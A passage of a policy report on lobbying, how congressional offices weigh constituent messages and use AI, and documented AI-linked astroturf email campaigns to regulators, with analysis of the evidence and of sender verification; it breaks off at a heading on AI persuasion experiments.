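Income records also help show what lobbyists provide. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by about 24%. The lobbyist presumably still knew as much about tax or farm policy, so the lost income looks like what clients had been paying for the connection.

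In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that when a politician moves to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tend to follow. A lobbyist with a friend on the agriculture committee may start working on banking when the friend switches to the banking committee. They also identified a group of experts whom politicians of the opposite party listen to, so expertise has some value. But lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise.

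Both studies measure what clients will pay for, and clients can overestimate how much a connection helps them. Still, a lobbyist who can switch from farming to banking is learning new subjects fairly quickly, and AI should make that even easier.

Researchers also disagree about how far lobbying pulls policy away from what the public wants. Butler and Miller describe one group of scholars who conclude that lobbying favours business and the upper class, and another who find that it has limited effects on officials and policy. The question is hard to settle partly because rich and middle-income people want the same thing on many issues, so only a minority of cases can show whose opinion counts. In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard (2021) reviewed the research and found no consensus, partly because results depend on how researchers handle that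 overlap. The size of any bias towards the wealthy that cheap AI might correct is therefore still in dispute.

### Who testifies before Congress

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the most complete study of who testifies before Congress. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. About 25% came from federal agencies and 17% from business, including trade associations and farm groups. State and local governments supplied 11%, membership associations 9%, and universities and think tanks 8%. Fewer than 3% were citizens speaking for themselves. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, although the count for the most recent years is incomplete.

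Ban and colleagues also measured how much analytical information witnesses gave, meaning falsifiable statements about a policy. They counted words associated with reasoning and information-seeking in transcripts of House hearings over about two decades, as a share of everything a witness said. Federal agency officials and researchers scored highest, and citizens and religious groups lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923.

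This measures vocabulary, so it can't be used to separate good analysis from bad. It fits common sense about who brings evidence and who brings experience. But it would be a poor guide to AI-assisted testimony, because a chatbot can add 32 analytical-sounding words to a citizen's statement in seconds without adding knowledge.

The committee chair, who comes from the majority party, has the final say over who is invited to testify, but since 1970 the minority has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Committees invite relatively more researchers and agency officials to hearings without a specific bill, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups once there is a bill to promote. Ban and colleagues interpret this as a shift from learning about a problem to building a case for a solution.

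Committees also invite relatively fewer agency officials and more people from universities and think tanks when the president belongs to the other party, particularly on the president's priorities. Mesa (2026) notes in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with a Republican president still in office. If the past pattern holds, outside researchers should find it somewhat easier to get invited.

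A committee also needs staff who can find good witnesses. In 1995 the new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given Congress fairly neutral advice on science. After that, the committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts invited far fewer technical witnesses. Perhaps staff need some expertise to know which experts to invite, and AI might provide part of it.

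It is very hard to tell whether testimony changes votes. A chair who supports a bill tends to invite witnesses who praise it, and the committee will probably approve the bill because the chair and the majority already supported it. The witnesses' organisations are usually also lobbying the same members in private. Members also use hearings to make speeches for voters and journalists, so their questions are a poor guide to what they learned. A proper test would have to assign witnesses to hearings at random, and chairs have little reason to agree to that.

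### What congressional staff say influences them

The Congressional Management Foundation has repeatedly asked congressional staff, who receive these messages, how much influence various kinds of contact with the Washington office might have on a lawmaker who has "not already arrived at a firm decision" on an issue. The table combines results from the foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011) and Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017). Just under 200 staff answered the question each time.

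| Type of contact | "A lot" of influence, 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 97% | 94% |
| Individual email | 19% | 88% | 92% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 82% | 83% |
| Form email | 1% | 51% | 56% |

Advocacy groups often quote the 94% figure, but it combines "some" and "a lot" of influence, which makes nearly every method look effective. The first column separates the methods much better. The foundation's training slides, *How to Hug a Porcupine*, show a similar gap, with 54% of staff saying constituent visits have a lot of influence and 7% saying the same of lobbyists. Those figures apparently come from the 2015 survey.

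There are good reasons to doubt that staff are this indifferent to lobbyists. Few aides would want to say, even in an anonymous survey, that a lobbyist has more influence than a voter. The slides also report that 81% of staff consider the position of groups with constituents in the district very important when recommending a vote, while only 21% say the same of their party leaders' position. Yet members vote with their party on the great majority of contested bills. Staff may not notice party leaders' influence when the member already agrees with them, but in that case their answers are a poor guide to what drives votes.

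The surveys also left out campaign donations. Fitch and colleagues say this is because policy staff seldom work on campaigns and donors rarely come up when members discuss policy. In the CREDO experiment, however, mentioning donors made it much easier to get a meeting. Some of the foundation's sponsors have an interest in the subject, including an association of association executives and Broadnet, which sells telephone town halls, one of the methods staff were asked to rate.

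The ranking of personal messages above form letters is more believable because it matches how offices handle their mail. In 2010, 53% of staff thought most form messages were sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval, and in 2015, 47% did. Many staff therefore distrusted mass email well before chatbots could write it.

The surveys also show what constituents leave out. In 2015, 91% of staff said it helps when a message explains how a bill would affect the district, but only 9% said messages frequently do so. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%. A chatbot could easily add the missing district information by looking up how many local hospitals or farms a bill would affect. It can't supply a true personal story unless the sender has one, so real stories may keep their value longer than district information does.

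Training seems to make people better prepared to meet congressional staff, at least in the staff's view. The foundation gave 44 food bank workers more than 40 hours of coaching, then surveyed the staff they met. About 97% of those staff called them very prepared, compared with 12% who say so of a typical constituent. There was no control group, and a well-prepared advocate may still not win a vote. But an AI tutor could offer much the same coaching to anyone, which would be a more promising use of AI than writing the message for them.

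Staff can value constituents' opinions and still misjudge them. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior staff to estimate how much their boss's constituents supported several policies. The staff's estimates were systematically wrong. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more skewed impressions, and staff also tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. The business groups may have skewed aides' impressions, or aides may have sought out groups that confirmed what they already believed. Even so, the study is a strong reason not to treat the foundation's surveys as proof that constituents get what they want.

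### The people an office hears from

One likely cause of these mistakes is that offices hear from an unusual minority. In his December 2025 testimony, Neblo reported that 25% of Democrats, 19% of Republicans and 18% of independents said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. College graduates were more likely to have done so. These figures are probably too high, for the reasons Neblo gave about the overall rate.

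*Constituent Engagement Survey Results* (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025), the technical report behind the testimony, shows how people made contact. Of the 219 who had done so, half sent an email, about a quarter signed a petition and a fifth used an advocacy website or app. Only 10% visited an office in person, or about 2% of all adults. Staff rate these visits most highly, but very few people make them, and those who do are unlikely to be typical of the district.

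Among those who hadn't made contact, about 37% said it was too difficult and 22% said it took too much time. A chatbot could help with both. About 40% thought members of Congress didn't care about people like them. Better drafting won't change that belief, and a reply obviously written by a machine could strengthen it. Only 21% thought an AI chatbot on a member's website would be an effective way to be heard, and 42% said they would be very unlikely to use one.

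British evidence suggests that campaigns add to this imbalance. The civic technology charity mySociety analysed 5,400 messages sent through its website in the third quarter of 2025 in *New report: WriteToThem Insights*. Most messages to MPs were about campaigns, and campaign messages came disproportionately from better-off areas. Requests for help with a personal problem were more evenly spread. The charity warns that its users may not be typical of everyone who writes to a politician. If they are typical, a tool that only makes campaigning easier may mostly amplify people who already take part.

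### How offices use AI themselves

By 2026 lawmakers' offices were increasingly likely to use AI on the messages they received, though estimates of how much vary. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, reported in an Axios article quoted by Currier (2026), 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches. The survey covered the administration and federal agencies as well as Congress, so the figure for lawmakers' offices could be quite different.

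Purchasing records cover only Congress and miss much of its AI use. Gizmodo's *What Is Congress's Favorite AI Tool?* reports that CNBC found $113,740 of House spending on named AI companies in twelve months, nearly 90% of it on ChatGPT. That is only about $260 per member, but it excludes free accounts and AI bundled into larger contracts. The House also bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that about half were in use.

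The survey and spending data differ on which party uses AI more. In the Penta survey, 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats said they used it daily. But Democratic members' offices spent $54,165 on identified AI purchases, while Republican offices spent $15,782, according to Quartz (2026). The survey also included agencies under a Republican administration that has pushed AI hard, which may explain some of the difference.

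For a third estimate, Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Congressional Record and every bill from the last two Congresses through the detection software Pangram. It classified 25% of the Record's documents from the latest three months as AI-generated. Most of that was probably routine. About 26% of "extensions of remarks", where members insert tributes and commentary, were largely written by AI, compared with only 3% of floor speeches. Decker found no sign that AI had changed the content of substantive bills. Detection software can make mistakes, and it can't detect when an aide uses a chatbot to decide what to think and then writes the text by hand.

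AI use also varies widely between congressional offices. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation told Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, that some members have banned AI while others have staff who use it for everything, and that many aides have never written a prompt. At the time of the June interview, the House had approved Claude but the Senate had not. Senate offices also lack permission to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety, according to McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*.

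Lawmakers' use of AI for research may be the use that matters most to lobbyists. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told the Post that he asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives, and compared it to talking to an expert. In South Dakota, where state legislators have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and legislation. A lobbyist's one-page summary may well have less influence in such a legislature than it did before chatbots.

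AI can give political advice as well as do research. A staffer for the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, built a program that read 114,647 social media posts over about six weeks and drafted lines for Jeffries to use. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, the program recommended hearings and oversight "rather than a bill". It also suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating the warning, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material, according to Mesa, who cited a report in The Washington Sun. Even if that is right, the case shows how an advocate's argument could reach a lawmaker's staff along with a recommendation to ignore it.

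AI doesn't always save offices time. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) argues that fixing AI-written bills leaves experts less time to help shape the policy. Marci Harris, who runs the POPVOX Foundation, told Quartz that lobbyists and constituents now use AI to send longer and more detailed material to staff who were already overwhelmed. The obvious response is for staff to use AI to shorten it.

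### When software reads the message first

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies lets citizens comment on draft laws through its website, and some drafts attract tens of thousands of comments. In written testimony for the December hearing, Wilson described how a tool called Ulysses 6 groups similar comments, analyses their sentiment and presents the main arguments for and against. No staff could read that many comments, so without such a tool most would probably go unread.

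A third of the congressional offices Abernathy studied didn't record which side a constituent took. Software could do better, and it could also pick out the few original arguments among 5,000 form letters, which an intern counting them might miss.

But a summary can lose the parts of a message that matter most. Suppose the woman in Ohio writes that she supports the AI testing bill only if small clinics are exempt, because her brother runs one and can't afford the paperwork. A summary might read "supports AI testing bill; concerned about cost". That would be accurate, but it leaves out the condition on her support and the story that might have gotten her email to a senior aide. An intern could make the same mistake on one letter, but software might repeat it on every similar letter.

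A summary can also separate a message from its sender. A rule bars House staff from telling a chatbot who a constituent is, so an aide who follows it has to remove the name and address first. The summary won't show whether the writer is a student or the district's largest employer. That could help staff treat messages more fairly, but it removes much of what made a constituent's contact persuasive in the experiments. Staff would have to add the sender's details back when they read the summary.

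Advocates will probably start writing for the software that summarises their letters. They may put the request and bill number in the first line and repeat the point they most want the summary to keep. A well-funded campaign could have AI write thousands of differently worded letters, so that a tool designed to find common themes reports a widespread concern. Neblo warned the subcommittee that poorly designed systems could favour "the loudest or most automated voices". He wants offices to use AI to free up staff time for talking to constituents, and thinks AI will do little for democracy otherwise.

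How much a summary weakens or distorts a message is still unknown. An experiment could measure this by giving some staff the original letters and others an AI summary, then asking both groups what the writers wanted and how strongly they felt, but nobody seems to have published one.

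## Machine-written messages sent to public officials

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, emailed some 7,100 US state legislators under the names of invented constituents. People wrote about half of the 32,400 emails, and GPT-3, a language model released more than two years before ChatGPT, wrote the rest. This appears to be the only published field experiment that sent AI-written letters to sitting lawmakers. It is now dated, because today's free chatbots make far fewer of the mistakes that exposed some of the letters as machine-written.

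Since then, campaigns have sent officials thousands of messages, and some of the people named as senders say they never wrote them. Most of these messages went to regulators and county boards rather than legislators, and it is often unclear whether AI wrote any of them.

### Letters from GPT-3

Kreps and Kriner describe their method in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health care and education. The researchers trained GPT-3 on those letters and had it write more. A program then sent each legislator about five emails, one every other day, some written by the students and some by GPT-3. To make the senders look real, the researchers combined common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census, according to Gothamist's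 *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023).

Legislators replied slightly less often to letters written by GPT-3 (15.4%) than to letters written by students (17.3%), a drop of about one reply in nine. With roughly 16,000 letters of each kind, the margin of error on the 1.9-point gap is a little under one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

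The gap came from half of the issues. GPT-3's letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes got replies about four percentage points less often than the students' letters. On gun control and health, the reply rates were virtually identical. GPT-3's letters did better on education, but Kreps and Kriner say that difference was not statistically significant. Each issue had only about 5,400 letters, which by a rough calculation gives a margin of error of two points. There is no obvious reason a language model would find taxes harder to write about than guns.

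Some offices noticed mistakes. One letter introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father. The legislator who received it agreed with the letter's view of gun rights, asked whether Rebecca was really the writer's name, and requested an in-person meeting. GPT-3 also could not reliably keep its right-wing letters on gun control ideologically consistent. Kreps and Kriner advised offices to watch for bland or repetitive text and for letters that mention nothing specific about the district. That advice is much less useful now, because current models can easily add local details such as the name of a hospital.

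### Why similar reply rates don't mean equal influence

Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy legislator wouldn't answer a clearly robotic message, so they treated a reply as a sign that the letter was credible. But the reply to Rebecca Johnson presumably counts as a success for GPT-3, even though the legislator had spotted the mistake and asked about it.

A reply is also the least consequential outcome a message can have. An office that sends the same standard letter to everyone who writes about guns will reply to moving and clumsy letters at the same rate, even if a staff assistant passes only the moving ones to a senior aide. The experiment didn't measure what happened inside the office or how lawmakers voted. The senators in Grose and colleagues' immigration experiment often answered letters on both sides of the issue, so a reply doesn't show which way a lawmaker leans.

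Both the machine-written and the human-written letters were also fake. Students wrote the human ones under invented names, so an office that checked whether senders were real constituents would have discounted both kinds equally. That would bring the two reply rates closer together for a reason unrelated to the writing. More than four in five letters of each kind got no answer, and we can't tell from the reply rates whether staff logged those letters, ignored them or recognised them as fakes.

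The result suggests only that, in 2020, a single AI-written letter could usually get through a state legislator's office about as well as a student's letter. It doesn't show how 500 such letters would affect a vote.

Later research has mostly studied the public. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch studied lawmakers' replies to constituents and found that AI could increase constituents' trust by making the replies more personal and responsive, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned survey experiment on whether people become less willing to contact their representatives when they learn that AI can write letters to lawmakers. Neither project tests whether AI-written letters influence lawmakers. No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2020 experiment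 with a current model, so the best evidence on newer tools comes from campaigns that journalists and officials happened to uncover.

### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

On June 6, 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, the rules would have charged manufacturers $100 per gas furnace and $50 per gas water heater, and five times as much for sales above a cap that tightened until 2036. Residents could still have bought gas appliances. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,490 premature deaths.

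Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Its agenda items normally attract fewer than ten comments. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells advocacy software it advertises as "AI-powered". The investigation is available in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

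Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns SoCalGas, a gas utility that campaigned against the rules. That makes a link to the utility plausible, but Klink did not answer the Times's questions about who paid for the emails or how much they cost.

Klink had already described the campaign in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. According to Klink, CiviClick guaranteed results and met its targets ahead of schedule in two rounds of outreach. The second round was necessary because the district had amended the rules, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. That round produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total of 20,000 covers both rounds, about 5,000 emails concerned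 a version of the rules that never came to a vote.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in the same article that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". Twenty thousand emails would be a response rate of about 4%, or less if some people wrote in both rounds. A campaign could plausibly get that response without forging anything, so the number of emails is weak evidence of fraud.

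Other details are more suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

This is the best-known recent case of AI astroturfing, but it may not have involved AI-written text. Clevinger has told the Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign, while confirming that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly skeptical of the denial. Clevinger had boasted in the sponsored article of sending "personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of standard form letters, but software could do that without AI by filling in a template. Planning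 Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that district staff examined the emails' language and metadata and still couldn't say definitively that AI had written them.

### What three denials out of five can support

The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent or authorised the messages. Takemura confirms that only five answered. Two said they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it.

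Five answers are far too few to conclude that 60% of the 20,000 emails were fake. Even if the five were a random sample of everyone named on the emails, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would disown their message would run from roughly 15% to 95%. If only 15% of the people named on the emails were unaware of them, a sample of five would still include three or more such people about one time in 40. With 200 answers and the same 60% result, the interval would shrink to about 53% to 67%.

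The five were probably not a random sample either. People who learn that a stranger has used their name may be angry enough to reply, while people who really did write may see no reason to, which would exaggerate the problem. But someone who has never heard of the rules might take the district's question for spam, and an invented person can't answer at all, which would understate it. The share of false emails among the 172 would be under 2% if all 167 people who didn't answer had sent theirs, and almost 99% if none of them had.

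The check supports the conclusion that some people's names probably appeared on messages without their knowledge. This assumes that the three people remembered correctly, and it is easy to click through an advocacy form and forget it. The district said that it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

### Did the emails decide the vote?

Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said they "won by one vote". Clevinger's claim doesn't fit the result of seven against and five in favour, because at least two of the seven would have had to switch for the rules to get a majority.

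Suppose the emails had a one in ten chance of changing each of the seven members' votes. If the members decided independently, the chance that the emails changed at least two votes would be about 15%. At one in five each, it would be about 42%. So even someone who thinks the emails were fairly powerful could reasonably believe the rules would have failed even without the emails.

The board had many other reasons to vote no. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, warned the board that his office would go to court over penalties on gas appliances. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. More than 200 people spoke for or against the rules at the meeting, and members who voted no worried about costs for households and the strain on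 the electric grid. The campaign's emails made the same argument about cost, so they might have made some of those members care more about it, but we can't tell from their stated reasons.

Most of the people who have spoken publicly about the emails have something to gain. Klink sells campaigns and Clevinger sells the software for them, so both benefit from a reputation for winning. The environmental groups that want an investigation also want the board to reconsider the rules, and their case is stronger if the opposition was fake and influenced the board. The insiders seem more credible, but they were also guessing about the emails' effect, because they had no comparison group of board members who got no emails.

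### A backlash in North Carolina

Another CiviClick campaign, in Forsyth County, North Carolina, failed. In July 2025 the county's seven commissioners began to receive emails supporting a plan by the energy company Williams to lay 24 miles of new gas pipeline. Soraghan (2025) reports in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* that Dan Besse, a Democratic commissioner, counted between 1,000 and 1,500 of these emails. The texts were nearly identical, one came from an address that began with "sexdemon", and some arrived at 3 a.m.

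Besse and the board's Republican chair, Don Martin, wrote back to some of the senders and learned that people had no idea what the two officials were talking about. Besse told Carolina Political Review in *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025) that nobody thanked them for responding, which was unusual, and that the few replies they got were all denials.

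Williams disputed that the emails were fake. A company representative said that residents had chosen to send them through a web page, could check the text first, and might have forgotten doing so. But Mike Atchie, who handled community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that outside groups had organised the messages and that the senders had opted in to supporting energy infrastructure in general. Clevinger said that a third party had used CiviClick on Williams's behalf and that CiviClick "does not run campaigns for anyone". This appears to conflict with Clevinger's account of outreach to half a million people in California.

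Atchie's account suggests that some messages may fall between real letters and forged ones. A person might tick a box in support of cheaper energy, and months later a campaign might use that permission to send an email in their name about a pipeline they have never heard of. The campaign's claim that the person opted in and the person's denial of having written the email would then both be true. This might also explain some of the Californian denials.

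The county can't approve or block the pipeline, but its commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously to ask federal regulators to deny a permit unless Williams resolved their safety and environmental concerns. Besse had not expected to get even four votes. Martin said the emails made people wonder whether they could believe anything else the company told them. But the commissioners had other objections, such as the danger of running the new pipe alongside three existing ones, and Besse doesn't think the emails alone caused the result.

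CiviClick says its AI message generator makes an email 86% less likely to be flagged as a form letter. The Forsyth County campaign doesn't seem to have used it much. Different wording might have prevented the first suspicions, but it wouldn't have helped once the commissioners wrote back.

### Ten disowned emails in the Bay Area

In March 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle reported similar allegations about emails to board members of the Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution around San Francisco. The Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the business association Bay Area Council, had used Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI features. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the Chronicle found at least 10 people who said they hadn't agreed to send theirs, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI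 Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). One of them, Anthony Clewis, called the letter forged.

Ten out of 85 is about 12%, which is a minimum for that batch because it counts only confirmed cases. The evidence is better in this respect than in Southern California, but it covers far fewer emails and still doesn't show that AI wrote any of them.

The emails asked for more study of how air rules affect the economy. In October, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that Chevron had given the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the council was campaigning against a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The council didn't say what the money was for. The disputed emails had come to light before that quarter began, so the payment is poor evidence that Chevron funded them.

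The campaign's effect is even harder to determine. In the spring, the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year, and the council claimed victory. But on May 13 the board decided to move forward with the rule, according to *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), a statement from Evergreen Action, which supports the rule. On September 2 the board adopted a policy on economic impact studies, the subject of the emails. The campaign may have contributed to that, but the council and its members were also lobbying openly for it.

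California lawmakers have asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Southern California campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Environmental groups have asked for an investigation of the Bay Area campaign. Officials elsewhere are also worried. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in several communities. Nearly all of these cases concern energy, but reporters and environmental groups watch energy companies closely, so similar campaigns on other subjects could easily have gone unnoticed.

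### Fake comments without modern AI

The largest known case predates all of these tools. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

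Fake comments came from both sides of the net neutrality debate. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketing, did the work. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). A 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality used an automated script to submit another 7.7 million fake comments.

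The commission repealed the rules, but the comments probably had little to do with it, since its chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal.

The 2017 comments show that faking public support on a huge scale didn't require a language model, but such models can make the fakes harder to spot. Kreps and Kriner wrote for Brookings that only 6% of those comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. A language model could cheaply give every comment its own wording. Repetition was an imperfect test, because real people send form letters too, but it helped officials decide which comments to examine.

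### Regulators are not legislators

The campaigns described here targeted a federal commission, two air districts and a county board, not Congress or a state legislature. The bodies targeted differ from legislators in ways that affect what a fake message can do.

Regulators often have a legal duty to ask for comments. Under the federal Clean Air Act, for example, every decision on a permit for a large polluting facility has to go through "notice and comment" (Michaels 2026, *Ask a Scientist*). The agency announces its plan and lets the public respond before it decides. California law also requires the Bay Area Air District to consider how new rules would affect residents and businesses, according to the district's *Socioeconomic Impact Analysis Policy*. A comment with good evidence about costs is therefore relevant to a question that the regulator has to answer, whereas a House member can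 ignore a letter on the same subject.

In principle, this should make regulators less easily swayed by the number of comments. Notice and comment is a way to collect facts and objections, and 20,000 copies of one objection contain no more facts than one copy. But the South Coast board includes county supervisors and city politicians who have their own voters to think about. Klink's campaign took advantage of this by looking for real voters in the members' constituencies. We may therefore learn more about elected lawmakers from the Southern California case than we would from a case about career regulators.

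How much an email campaign stands out also depends on how much mail the recipient usually gets. Twenty thousand emails are extraordinary for an agency that normally gets fewer than ten comments on an item. Split evenly among the 435 members of the House, they would come to about 46 each, and House offices were already receiving 1,000 or more contacts a week in 2013.

### What 50 letters are worth

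Suppose an office thinks there is a 30% chance that concern about a bill is widespread in its district, and then it receives 50 letters. When letters take effort to write, the chance of receiving that many is 60% if concern is widespread and 5% if it isn't. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the value of a letter changes.

Out of 1,000 bills like this one, concern would be widespread for 300. Fifty letters would arrive for 60% of those, or 180, and for 5% of the other 700, or 35. The office would therefore get 50 letters on 215 bills, and concern would be widespread for 180 of them, or 84%. So the letters raise the office's estimate of the chance that concern is widespread from 30% to 84%.

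Now suppose that AI makes letters easier to write. Fifty letters arrive for 90% of the bills that cause widespread concern, because more of the people who care find time to write. They also arrive for 60% of the other bills, because a small group can now produce 50 letters about almost anything. The office therefore gets 50 letters about 270 bills that cause widespread concern and 420 that don't. Only 39% of the bills that draw 50 letters cause widespread concern, so 50 letters are now very weak evidence of it.

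Machine-written letters do harm when they often arrive on issues few people care about, even if the letters are as well written as before and most of the people who care are honest. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator who has introduced a bill on AI-generated comments, told Planning Magazine that AI could make speaking up take no effort.

Silence, however, becomes slightly more informative once anyone can write in seconds, because an office has more reason to think that people who haven't written don't care much. If the 50 letters don't arrive, the office's estimate falls to about 10%, compared with about 15% when writing takes effort.

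### How checking senders helps

Checking who sent the letters can restore much of the lost information. Suppose the office asks the senders to confirm their letters. A batch from a district where concern is widespread passes this check 90% of the time, but a batch from a small group passes 10% of the time, because most of its senders are invented or never agreed to write. Then 243 of the 270 batches about bills that cause widespread concern pass, along with 42 of the other 420. A pass raises the office's estimate of the chance that concern is widespread to 85%, about the same as when every letter took effort, and a failure lowers it to about 7%.

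That assumes the small groups are cheating. Suppose instead that half of the 420 batches come from campaigns that recruited 50 real constituents, each of whom pressed a button and would confirm it. Those batches would pass the check as easily as the ones that reflect widespread concern.

| Situation | Chance of 50 letters (that pass any check) if concern is widespread | Chance if it is not | Office's estimate afterwards |
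|---|---|---|---|
| Writing takes effort | 60% | 5% | 84% |
| Writing is cheap | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Cheap, but the office checks senders | 81% | 6% | 85% |
| The same check, but half the small campaigns recruit real people | 81% | 30% | 54% |

An identity check can confirm that a constituent exists and agreed to a message, but not how much the constituent cares. In Britain, according to Planning Magazine, an AI service lets people register an objection to housing projects and then sends it to every project under review. A council that receives these objections can't assume that the senders have looked at each project. Offices that want to know how strongly people feel will need something that still takes effort, such as a conversation. They could also survey a representative sample of the district, as Butler and Nickerson did in New Mexico.

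Software that detects AI text is a poor substitute for checking who sent a message. Kreps and Kriner reported in 2023 that detectors could reach an accuracy of nearly 90%, but even a perfect detector would flag a letter that a real constituent wrote with a chatbot's help and miss a forged letter that a person had typed.

The South Coast district's experience suggests that officials should ask for confirmation when a message arrives, not months later. At the district's 3% response rate, an office that followed up on 50 letters would hear back from one or two people. The district is considering a secure comment portal and a system requiring human verification. One planner who advises on online engagement suggests asking for a ZIP code, which is easy for residents and protects their privacy. But a campaign with a database of residents already has their ZIP codes, so this would mainly stop careless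 fakes. A verification code sent to a phone number or address the official has on file would be harder to get around.

Stricter checks will also put off some real people. Even Plummer, a critic of the CiviClick campaign, warned that safeguards could discourage the public from taking part. In the district's own check, only two of the 172 people confirmed their emails. If the same proportion of all senders had done so, the 20,000 emails would have shrunk to about 230, still far more than the handful of comments the board usually gets.

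## Experiments on whether AI changes political opinions

The GPT-3 letters experiment counted replies, so it couldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind. Other researchers have measured changes of mind directly, but in the general public. Most participants were adults in the United States or Britain paid by a survey company to take part, and none of the experiments described here set out to recruit lawmakers or their staff.

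### How the experiments work

Nearly all of these experiments share a design. Participants rate how much they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to chat with a language model instructed to argue for one side, or to a control group that chats about something else or doesn't chat at all. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

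A control group is needed because people's answers can change even without the chat. Suppose researchers pick people who oppose a rule and whose support for it averages 30. Average support rises to 42 among those who have the chat, but it also rises to 33 in the control group, because people chosen for an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time. The researchers can therefore attribute only 9 points of the 12-point increase to the chat. Those 9 points are an average change on the scale and don't mean that 9% of people switched sides.

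The design guarantees that people see the argument, because they are paid to. It can't show how many would have listened otherwise.

### What makes a model persuasive

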